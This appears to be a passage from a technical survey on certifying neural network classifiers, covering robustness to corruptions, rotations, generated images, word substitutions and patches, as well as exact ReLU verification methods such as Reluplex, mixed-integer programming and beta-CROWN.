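A network might withstand changes that its certificate doesn't cover. Mao and colleagues tested this with MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST digit images with 15 kinds of corruption that none of their networks had seen in training. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Compared with ordinary training, certified training raised this ratio greatly for some corruptions and lowered it significantly for others. On MNIST-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, certified and adversarial training both helped against blur, noise and pixelation but worked poorly against changes in brightness and contrast.

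Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to locality, since blur and noise keep an image close to the original while a brightness change shifts every pixel. This fits the geometry, because an MNIST network certified at radius 0.3 must keep the same prediction when the whole image brightens by up to 0.3. Most of its brightness errors must therefore come from larger shifts.

*RAMP* (2024) compares CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained in different norms with Winninghand, a network that Diffenderfer and colleagues designed in 2021 for natural corruptions. The RAMP network is trained against several norms at once. The table shows accuracy on common corruptions and on six attacks that include artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all six attacks.

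| Network | Common corruptions | Six attacks, average | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1-trained | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| l_2-trained | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| l_∞-trained | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| Winninghand | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

On natural corruptions, the l_p-trained networks are 13 to 18 percentage points less accurate than Winninghand, the specialised network. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a similar accuracy to theirs, 75.2 percent, for an adversarially trained network under the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10. The l_p-trained networks do better under deliberate attack. They have some protection against other kinds of attack, whereas for every image at least one of the six attacks succeeds against Winninghand.

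Adversarial training with l_p attacks doesn't always protect a network against other kinds of attack. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), researchers gave an ImageNet classifier one epoch of this training and then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. The training made the classifier more vulnerable to them. This result may not be typical, because the researchers had first implanted hidden triggers in the classifier and one epoch is a short training run.

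In the largest comparison, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested adversarially robust networks under 23 shifts in the data and six unfamiliar kinds of attack. Robustness fell considerably, but the networks that were most robust in the standard test also tended to be most robust after the shift. They describe this relation, based on 706 networks, as almost perfectly linear. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong link between a method's rank in certified accuracy and its rank on corrupted digits. The two results are compatible because *OODRobustBench* covers networks of very different quality, while the six certified methods differ by only about 0.3 percentage points on MNIST at radius 0.3, too little for their ranking to mean much.

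### The case for norm balls

One argument for norm balls is that they are precise. Two laboratories using the same pixel scale can check whether an image lies in a ball by subtracting the original image and measuring the difference, and they will get the same answer, though they might never agree on whether the image "still looks like a 3". A proof needs an exact input set, and Tramèr and colleagues could show that a certificate covered the wrong images only because its input set was exactly defined.

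Fixing the norm and radius can also help make results comparable across papers, but it does not ensure a fair comparison. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models publicly on this basis, because researchers' own evaluations often contained errors and overstated robustness. Mao and colleagues found that papers on certified training often copied the published numbers for rival methods, even though the verifier and time limit differed. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published results put the best recent methods 0.52 percentage points ahead of plain interval training. When they tuned all the methods equally well, the lead shrank to 0.15 points.

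The claim that l_p robustness is necessary for any broader robustness is true if every image in the ball keeps its label, because a classifier that withstands all harmless changes then withstands those in the ball. On MNIST at radius 0.4, some images in the ball change label, so the claim is false. Judging by the hand-made digits, a classifier that always agreed with people could obtain certificates for only about 12 percent of the images. Robustness in one norm can still help in others, and *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against l_∞ attacks is surprisingly effective against attacks in other norms.

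Even with a small ball, the claim applies only to worst-case robustness. Winninghand had the highest accuracy on common corruptions but no robustness to attacks, so a network that has to handle bad weather and camera noise but not attacks may not need l_p robustness.

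## Certificates for rotations, generated images, word changes and other input sets

Even a small rotation can move a photograph far outside any norm ball that verifiers can certify. A verifier can still cover rotations if it is given a description of the set of rotated photographs. Most verifiers accept only balls, boxes and other sets with flat sides, and rotated images form none of these. The usual solution is to enclose the rotated images in a larger set that the verifier does accept. As with any relaxation, the verifier may then fail to certify a network that classifies every rotation correctly.

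### Why rotations are hard to enclose

A rotation has one parameter, the angle θ. As θ grows, the rotated image traces a curve through the space of all images. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back by θ. The resulting point usually falls between pixels of the original, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). The pixel's value changes continuously with θ but has a kink wherever the point crosses into a new group of four pixels.

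A simpler example of the difficulty is a white dot on a black row that moves right by s pixels, where s lies between 0 and 1. Interpolation gives the dot's old pixel the value 1 − s and its new pixel the value s. If a verifier keeps only an interval for each pixel, both values can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set includes an image with two white dots and an image with none. Keeping each value as a linear function of s excludes both images, because the two values must then add up to 1.

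Linear functions no longer describe the pixel values exactly when the dot moves by up to two pixels. The middle pixel rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its best linear lower bound is 0 throughout. At s = 1 the true image has one white dot in the middle, but the linear bounds also allow a black middle pixel with a half-bright dot on each side. Splitting the range at s = 1 makes the bounds exact, since every pixel value is linear on each half.

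The image with two half-bright dots is the average of the first and last images in the movement. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) prove that if a single linear relaxation certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. For example, averaging a vertical stroke turned 45 degrees to the left with the same stroke turned 45 degrees to the right gives a grey X. If a network classifies that X as a different symbol, a verifier based on linear relaxation cannot certify the whole range of angles at once, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly. The verifier has to split the range.

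### DeepG and its successors

In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which computes a line below and a line above each pixel's value over a range of angles. Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). The lower line takes three steps:

1. Sample some angles and compute the pixel's value at each. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all these points with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ.
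2. Bound how far this line rises above the true curve between the samples. DeepG divides the range into pieces, evaluates the excess at the middle of each piece and adds an allowance for how fast it can change. It keeps splitting the piece with the highest bound until the answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the excess is at most 0.10.
3. Lower the line by that amount, which gives 0.97 − 0.90θ. This line is below the curve at every angle in the range.

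The same procedure in reverse gives the upper line. DeepG passes the lines to the verifier DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds through the network with the angle θ as the underlying input. The final lower bound on the margin is a linear function of θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range.

Some looseness comes from the gap between each pair of lines, and some comes from the relaxation of the network. DeepG bounds the whole calculation of a pixel at once, which avoids the errors that accumulate when each addition and multiplication is bounded separately. In the researchers' tests on shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90 percent of MNIST images, bounding each operation separately certified 14 percent, and intervals certified none.

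DeepG certified 87.8 percent of the MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, compared with 7.1 percent using intervals. On CIFAR-10, it also certified 87.8 percent for rotations of up to 10 degrees. These are percentages of the images that the network classified correctly before rotation. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 71.2 percent of all images correctly, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5 percent.

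The share of images DeepG could certify depended heavily on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, it certified 12 percent of images on an ordinary MNIST network and 46.5 percent on one trained with shifted images. Random shifts fooled this second network on only 4 percent of images, so about half were neither certified nor fooled. Adding adversarial training against small pixel changes raised the certified share to 77 percent, probably because the gap between the two lines acts like pixel noise.

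*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve. Two upper lines are enough to match the tent shape of the moving dot exactly. On the 30-degree MNIST test, the method certified 92.9 percent of the correctly classified images. More than half of the improvement over DeepG came from a more precise verifier, since single lines with the same verifier reached 90.8 percent. The extra lines helped more when the researchers did not split the range. On a small convolutional network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the extra lines raised the certified share of 50 images from 20 to 48 percent.

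Splitting more finely helps more than adding lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG for graphics processors. It replaces the linear program with a direct formula. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact and computes the best slope. It also checks a fixed grid of angles instead of splitting pieces one after another.

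Super-DeepG certified 86 percent of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees when the range was split into 6-degree intervals. With 1-degree intervals it certified 98 percent, which is every image the network classified correctly. The original DeepG also reached 98 percent with 1-degree intervals, so its lower result in 2019 was largely due to coarser splitting. With 1-degree intervals, DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds, partly because DeepG ran without a graphics processor.

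Finer splitting does not always make up for a loose relaxation, however. Cohen and colleagues also tested FGV, a very fast method that uses intervals. On a CIFAR-10 network with no special training for FGV, it certified 23 percent of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Making the angle intervals ten times narrower, at two millionths of a degree, took 443 seconds per image and certified no more images. Super-DeepG certified 65 percent in 1.9 seconds per image. On a network trained specifically for FGV, both methods certified about 63 percent, because training had adapted the network to the verifier, as also happens with interval bounds on norm balls.

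### Adding the transformation to the network

Mohapatra and colleagues put the transformation inside the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of the classifier that take the parameters of a change as input and produce the changed image. The original image is fixed and becomes part of the weights. For a change in contrast c and brightness b, a pixel with value x becomes (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute this exactly:

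ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

An existing verifier can certify an l_p ball around (c, b) = (0, 0), which has two dimensions instead of thousands. Only the relaxation of the added layers introduces new looseness.

The gain is large for colour changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, converting a hue change into separate pixel intervals certified an average shift of 0.2 degrees around the colour wheel. The added layers raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the range raised it to 58. A grid search found misclassifications at 87 degrees on average, so the true average limit lies between 58 and 87 degrees.

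Rotation is much less linear. Without splitting, Semantify-NN certified an average of 0.6 degrees on an MNIST network and 0.008 degrees on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Splitting every range finely enough to fix this would take about 40,000 parts. To reduce the computation, Semantify-NN computes each neuron's bounds separately for many small ranges, merges the results into one interval per neuron, and uses a single relaxation for all the ranges. With 100 ranges in every half degree, the averages rose to 46 degrees on MNIST and 10.7 degrees on CIFAR-10. The grid search found errors at 51 and 31 degrees, so the CIFAR-10 certificates are still quite loose. Each certificate also rules out only one randomly chosen rival class.

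### Smoothing over the transformation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. For some transformations, such as Gaussian blur, it randomizes the transformation's parameter instead of adding noise to the pixels. (Here "Gaussian" refers to the shape of the blur.) If blur is measured by its squared radius, blurring an image by α and then by β gives the same result as blurring it once by α + β.

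TSS blurs each copy by a random amount Z before the vote. If an attacker has already blurred the image by α, each copy has a total blur of α + Z instead of Z. The attack changes thousands of pixels but only shifts the distribution of the blur amount by α.

Suppose Z has an exponential distribution with mean m, and the predicted class wins at least a share p of the votes on the original image. At any blur above α, the density of α + Z is e^(α/m) times the density of Z. Votes for other classes made up at most 1 − p of the total, so after the attack they make up at most e^(α/m)(1 − p). The prediction survives while this stays below one half, which means

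α < m · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every blur up to α = 39.1. TSS estimates p from 100,000 random copies, and the result holds with 99.9 percent confidence. TSS reached a certified accuracy of 90.6 percent on MNIST and 51.6 percent on ImageNet for every blur up to α = 36. Blur can only be positive, and Li and colleagues find that exponential noise certifies larger blurs than Gaussian noise does.

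Changes in brightness and whole-pixel shifts add up in the same way, provided that a shifted image fills its empty edge by reflection. Rotations do not. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees interpolates it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30 degrees. For rotations, TSS therefore returns to ordinary smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise:

1. It rotates the image to a series of evenly spaced angles.
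2. At each angle, the vote certifies an l_2 ball around the rotated image. Let R be the smallest of the certified radii.
3. It proves that every image at an angle in between lies within R of one of the sampled images.

The third step requires a bound on the interpolation error, the largest distance from any rotated image to its nearest sample. TSS measures this distance at many finer angles and adds an allowance for how much it could change between them. On CIFAR-10 it used 556 main angles, with 200 finer ones in each gap. Only the main angles need votes, at up to 10,000 each, so one certificate can take 5.6 million runs of the network. In practice it takes far fewer, because TSS stops voting at an angle once the radius is clearly large enough, and gives up if the radius is too small.

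This certificate covers all images close to any rotated copy of the input, so the network must also withstand pixel changes that no rotation causes. TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle, about a fifth of the image, because rotation would otherwise change the corners abruptly.

The table gives certified accuracies, which count all test images.

| Method | MNIST, ±30° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | Guarantee |
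|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG (2019) | 86% | 62.5% | deterministic |
| TSS (2020) | 97.4% (±50°) | 70.6% | 99.9% confidence |
| Several lines per pixel (2024) | 91% | not reported | deterministic |
| Super-DeepG (2026) | 98% | 65% | deterministic |

The rows use different networks and test images, so small differences between their results mean little. Larger images are still difficult to certify. TSS certified 30.4 percent of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of Tiny-ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network that was not trained for rotations. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus and want to verify runway detection, rule out smoothing because they need a deterministic guarantee.

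### Images from a generator

There is no known formula for how a face changes when a person smiles, but a generator can learn such changes from examples. A generator is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) notes that changing z gradually often changes the image in a way that people can interpret.

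To certify a classifier against such changes, a verifier connects it to the generator G, forming a single neural network, and bounds the margin g(G(z)). If z ranges over a box in latent space, the verifier can use the same bounds as for an l_∞ ball. If z moves along a straight segment between two latent vectors, there is only one parameter, as with a rotation. The generator makes the bounds looser because the verifier has to relax the generator's layers too, and errors from these layers pass through the entire classifier.

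*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) requires each kind of image change to match a single direction in the generative model's latent space, and the image to change continuously along that direction. Generative models rarely meet both requirements without modification.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. With 10 latent numbers, these images form a set of at most 10 dimensions within the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so almost any sensor noise takes a real photograph outside the set. The original photograph may also be missing from it, because finding a latent vector for the photograph and generating the image again usually gives only a close copy. The set can also include images that should get a different label. If the direction for "smiling" also changes who the person is, a face recognition system should not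 keep its answer. Someone has to look at the generated images to check for this, and norm balls have the same labelling problem.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* also defines probabilistic certificates. When a generator produces the inputs, the certified probability applies to the generated images, which may differ from photographs.

### Word substitutions

In text, the allowed changes form a finite set. Suppose a review contains the phrase "good film", where "good" can be replaced with "great" or "fine" and "film" with "movie" or "picture". Each word has three options, counting the original, so there are nine possible phrases and a program can test them all. With 50 such words there are 3⁵⁰ possible texts, about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to test.

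A network first converts each word to a list of numbers called an embedding. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) encloses all the allowed embeddings in intervals and propagates these through the network. These intervals can also include embeddings that belong to no word. Suppose a phrase has two words, each with three options whose embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin is 3 minus the sum of all four numbers. Each word contributes at most 1 to the sum, so the margin of any real phrase is at least 1. But the smallest box around the three embeddings is a square that includes the corner (1, 1), which belongs to no word. If both words take this value, the margin is −1, so the certificate fails even though every real phrase has a positive margin.

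*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a tighter set, a simplex whose corners are the allowed inputs. For one word in the example, this is the triangle between the three embeddings. A linear function takes its minimum over a triangle at a corner, so the bound on the margin becomes exactly 1. The triangle still contains points between words, and these can lower the bound once the network has nonlinear layers.

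Interval bounds also grow looser with depth, and training a network to tighten them has worked mainly for shallow text models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a usable interval result for BERT, a deep language model. The paper's own method certified 76.45 percent on IMDB film reviews and 90.58 percent on Yelp business reviews.

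The simplex method covers character substitutions, so *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) is too broad in describing interval methods as inapplicable to models that read characters or parts of words. Parts of words are harder to handle because a replacement word may split into a different number of parts, which shifts everything after it. "Structure-free" methods avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box, but they can reduce accuracy. One of them, SAFER, added some robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96 to 82 percent.

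All these certificates depend on the list of allowed substitutions. If the list treats "fine" as a synonym of "great", the certificate may require the model to give the same answer for a lukewarm review and an enthusiastic one. If the list omits a common misspelling, the certificate does not cover that misspelling.

### Patches and moved brightness

A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, covers part of an image. If the patch has a fixed colour, it has only finitely many positions and sizes, so the verifier can get an exact result by running the network on every possible patched image. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for square patches, usually in about a second or less per image. The average certified side length was about 11 pixels on MNIST and 3.3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

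If an attacker can choose what the patch shows, there are too many possible images to test. At each position, though, the possible images form a box in which the covered pixels range from 0 to 1 and all others stay fixed. A 5 by 5 patch fits into an MNIST image at 576 positions, so the verifier has to certify 576 boxes. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that patches give a verifier linear constraints directly, while geometric changes need an enclosure such as DeepG's. For occlusions, *OccRob* (2023) provides a sound and complete method that encodes the problem for a solver of logical and arithmetic constraints.

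Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness has to move. Moving one unit of brightness by one pixel is a distance of 1, and moving it by ten pixels is a distance of 10. In l_1 distance both changes have size 2, because one pixel loses a unit and another gains one. The one-pixel shift of the striped image, which was the largest possible change in every norm, has a Wasserstein distance of only 1 per unit of brightness. But no limit on Wasserstein distance, however large, allows an overall increase in brightness, because the total has to stay the same.

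This set also leads back to a norm ball. Any movement of brightness consists of flows between neighbouring pixels, and its cost is the sum of the absolute flows, which is an l_1 norm. For a linear function a·x + b and a budget of ε, the minimum is therefore at least

a·x₀ + b − ε · max|aᵢ − aⱼ|,

where the maximum runs over neighbouring pixels i and j. The most damaging plan sends all the flow between the two neighbours whose coefficients differ most. The bound can be loose because that pixel may not have enough brightness to give away.

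### Boxes and balls in other spaces

Almost all of these methods still rely on a box or a ball. DeepG certifies an interval of angles, Semantify-NN certifies a ball of transformation parameters, and generator methods certify a box of latent values. Text verifiers use boxes or simplices of embeddings, and TSS covers rotations with l_2 balls around sampled images. The clear exceptions are the methods that test every member of a finite set.

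The new space usually has far fewer dimensions, which makes it practical to split the set into parts and certify each one. A verifier can divide a 60-degree range into 60 parts. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. This advantage shrinks as the set includes more kinds of change. Dividing each of five parameters into ten intervals produces 100,000 parts.

A real camera may rotate, face different lighting and add noise at the same time, and a certificate for rotations alone doesn't cover these combinations. Li and colleagues certified robustness on CIFAR-10 to combinations of rotations of up to 10 degrees, brightness changes of up to 10 percent, and any further pixel change with an l_2 norm of at most 0.05. Certified accuracy was 64.2 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for rotations alone.

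## Why ReLU networks can be certified exactly, and what choosing ReLU costs

Splitting a range of angles into small intervals tightens a rotation certificate, but the verifier still has to relax the network on each interval. ReLU networks allow another kind of split that needs no relaxation. Each ReLU is either on, passing its preactivation through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and its minimum is easy to compute exactly.

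### Certification by cases

The two-neuron network from the section on norm balls has the margin g(x) = 1.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds gave a minimum of −0.75 and linear bounds gave −0.25. Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 1.25 − 2x₁ | 0.25, at (0.5, 0) |
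| on | off | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | 1.25 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.25, at (0.5, 0.5) |
| off | on | −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | 1.25 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.25, at (0.5, −0.5) |
| off | off | −x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Every input belongs to at least one row, which confirms the true minimum of 0.25.

The same argument works for deeper networks. The preactivations in the first hidden layer are linear functions of the input. With a fixed pattern, each ReLU outputs either its preactivation or zero, so the preactivations in the next layer are linear too, and so on up to the margin. Requiring a ReLU to be on or off therefore adds a linear inequality. An l_1 or l_∞ ball is also defined by linear inequalities, so each pattern gives a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. An l_2 ball adds one convex quadratic constraint, which is also manageable.

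Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that the input set can be any union of polytopes (sets with flat sides), so it need not be a ball.

Exact certification is difficult because there can be so many patterns. A ReLU whose preactivation bounds have the same sign has only one possible state. If n ReLUs are undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, although some may not occur for any input. One of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers has 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 on average are undecided within an l_∞ radius of 0.1. With 121 undecided, there are up to 2¹²¹, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶, patterns.

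### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether an input set contains an input that violates a given linear requirement on a ReLU network's output. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", holds.

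Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not r" is 1 − r, and the clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the values of all k clauses, and the sum reaches k only if every clause is true. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The expression Katz and colleagues use for this mistakenly accepts 0.5 as well. The theorem still holds, since one can instead require r − ReLU(2r − 1) = 0, which is true only when r is 0 or 1.

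Hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out fast answers on the networks that people actually train.

### How exact verifiers avoid most of the cases

Exact verifiers save time by ruling out many activation patterns at once. If a bound proves the margin positive with only a few ReLUs fixed, the verifier doesn't need to check the possible states of the others.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting for as long as it can. It belongs to a family of programs known as SMT solvers (for satisfiability modulo theories), which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. It searches for a violating input and treats the numbers before and after each ReLU as separate variables:

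1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.
2. Look for a ReLU whose two values do not match. Change one of them, then repair any linear constraint that this breaks.
3. Split a ReLU into an on case and an off case only after repairing it several times without success. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five.

In the two-neuron network, a violation would need ReLU outputs that add up to at least 1.25, and each output is at most 1. Reluplex might start at the input (0.5, 0.5) with outputs 1 and 0.25. The second output should be 0 there, but lowering it makes the sum too small. Moving the input to (0.5, 0.25) corrects the second output but makes the first output wrong. The repairs keep failing because no violation exists, so Reluplex eventually splits the second ReLU into two cases. If it is off, the first output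 would have to be 1.25, which is impossible. If it is on, splitting the first ReLU rules out the remaining two cases, so the proof takes three cases instead of four.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs. For a different requirement, it found an input on which the network gave the wrong advice, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations.

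Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Suppose a ReLU has preactivation z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output y. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0 and the second requires z ≤ 0, which is exactly the ReLU's off state. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z and the first requires z ≥ 0, which is exactly the on state.

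The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible y is then u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that linear bound propagation uses. If this relaxation is inconclusive, the solver fixes some of the variables to 0 or 1 and tries again. Tight values of l and u make the solver much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with symmetric bounds, −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image on the classifier above rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

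With tight bounds, the solver examined fewer than two cases per image on average, despite the 121 undecided ReLUs. The table shows other MNIST classifiers at the same radius.

| Training | ReLUs | Undecided | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, by linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Certified, by linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
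| Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Certified, by semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The solving time depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network. For the 500-ReLU network, the solver often hit its 20-minute limit, so the share of test images that an attacker can get misclassified is known only to be between 14.4 and 30.8 percent.

An exact answer can reveal large errors in the estimates from both attacks and relaxations. For a network trained for radius 0.4, the true worst-case error rate was 49.0 percent, but a strong attack caused errors on only 39.2 percent of the test images, and the best earlier verifier failed to certify 62.5 percent.

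*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a branch-and-bound verifier that also splits ReLUs, but it replaces the linear programs with linear bound propagation, which runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Suppose it splits the first ReLU in the two-neuron network. In the off case, the linear bound is 0.75 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with minimum 0.25, so this case is finished. In the on case, the bound is 0.75 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, with minimum −0.25. Splitting the second ReLU raises this minimum to 0.25.

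The dual-norm formula minimizes over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case being checked. Suppose that in a case with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the linear lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its minimum over the ball is −0.35, at (0.5, 0.5), which lies outside the case. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds the term β(x₁ + x₂), where β ≥ 0. This term is never positive for inputs in the case, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 0.5, the bound becomes 0.4 − 0.5x₁, and the formula gives 0.15, which is the exact minimum of the original linear bound within the case.

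The verifier improves β by gradient steps, and it can stop at any time because every nonnegative β gives a valid bound. If no input fits a case, increasing β raises the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. Splitting with ordinary CROWN bounds cannot detect such empty cases, so it isn't complete on its own. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with splitting is both sound and complete.

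On a small CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN took an average of 118 seconds to check one image against one rival class, and 3 percent of the checks exceeded an hour. An earlier branch-and-bound verifier that solved linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds, and 36 percent of its checks exceeded an hour. β-CROWN went through about 200 times as many cases but spent far less time on each.

Splitting also makes a large difference on networks that were not trained for certification. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1 percent of 200 images, while β-CROWN certified 70.5 percent, close to the upper limit of 76.5 percent set by attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, β-CROWN certified 46.5 percent and the upper limit was 65 percent, so nearly a fifth of the images remained undecided.

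### Other layers made of straight pieces

Case splitting requires only that the network consist of finitely many linear pieces. Convolutions, average pooling, skip connections and batch normalization (as used after training) are already linear. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, has two pieces like ReLU and needs the same split. It is also just as hard in the worst case, because two leaky ReLUs can reproduce a ReLU:

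ReLU(z) = (leaky(z) + 0.01·leaky(−z)) / 0.9999.

Max-pooling returns the largest of several inputs, so it needs one case for each input that could be the largest. Suppose four inputs lie in the intervals [0, 1], [1, 1.5], [2, 3] and [2.5, 4]. The fourth is at least 2.5, which rules out the first two and leaves two cases. Tjeng and colleagues encode these cases with one 0-or-1 variable per remaining input, exactly one of which must be 1. Katz and colleagues only speculated that Reluplex would extend to max-pooling.

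Curved activations such as sigmoid have no linear pieces, so fixing a finite set of states does not make the network linear.

### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

All these proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers, whereas computers round. The rounding can make a certificate false in two ways.

One way a certificate can be wrong is through rounding errors in the verifier. Reluplex uses double-precision arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Completeness proofs don't prevent rounding errors, and neither does the freedom to choose any β in β-CROWN, because the verifier still computes the final bound in rounded arithmetic.

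The other is that the network in the proof can differ from the network in use. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same weights. A smallest margin of 0.25 is much larger than such differences in a two-neuron network, but a margin of 10⁻⁸ in a large network may not be.

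A verifier can allow for rounding error by requiring the margin to exceed a proven limit on that error. Katz and colleagues also suggest repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic, or producing a proof that a separate program can check. Adversarial examples are easier to confirm because one can run the deployed network on them.

### The limit of relaxing each ReLU separately

Large networks often have too many undecided ReLUs for exact methods, so verifiers must rely mostly on a relaxation. The tightest convex relaxation of a single undecided ReLU with input between l and u is a triangle, bounded below by the two linear pieces of the ReLU and above by the chord joining its values at l and u.

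Even this does not certify the two-neuron network at radius 0.5. The lower bound on the margin depends only on the upper sides of the triangles, the same lines that gave −0.25 before. Better slopes or a better solver cannot help, because the looseness comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, using only its own preactivation.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in trained networks. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds possible with such relaxations, which only slightly improved on the certified radii from an existing fast method. An attack found adversarial examples 1.5 to 5 times farther away than those radii. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but the best relaxation's error bounds were also far from the exact error rates computed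 by mixed-integer programming. The theory behind this barrier also covers sigmoid and tanh, so the problem is not due to ReLU alone.

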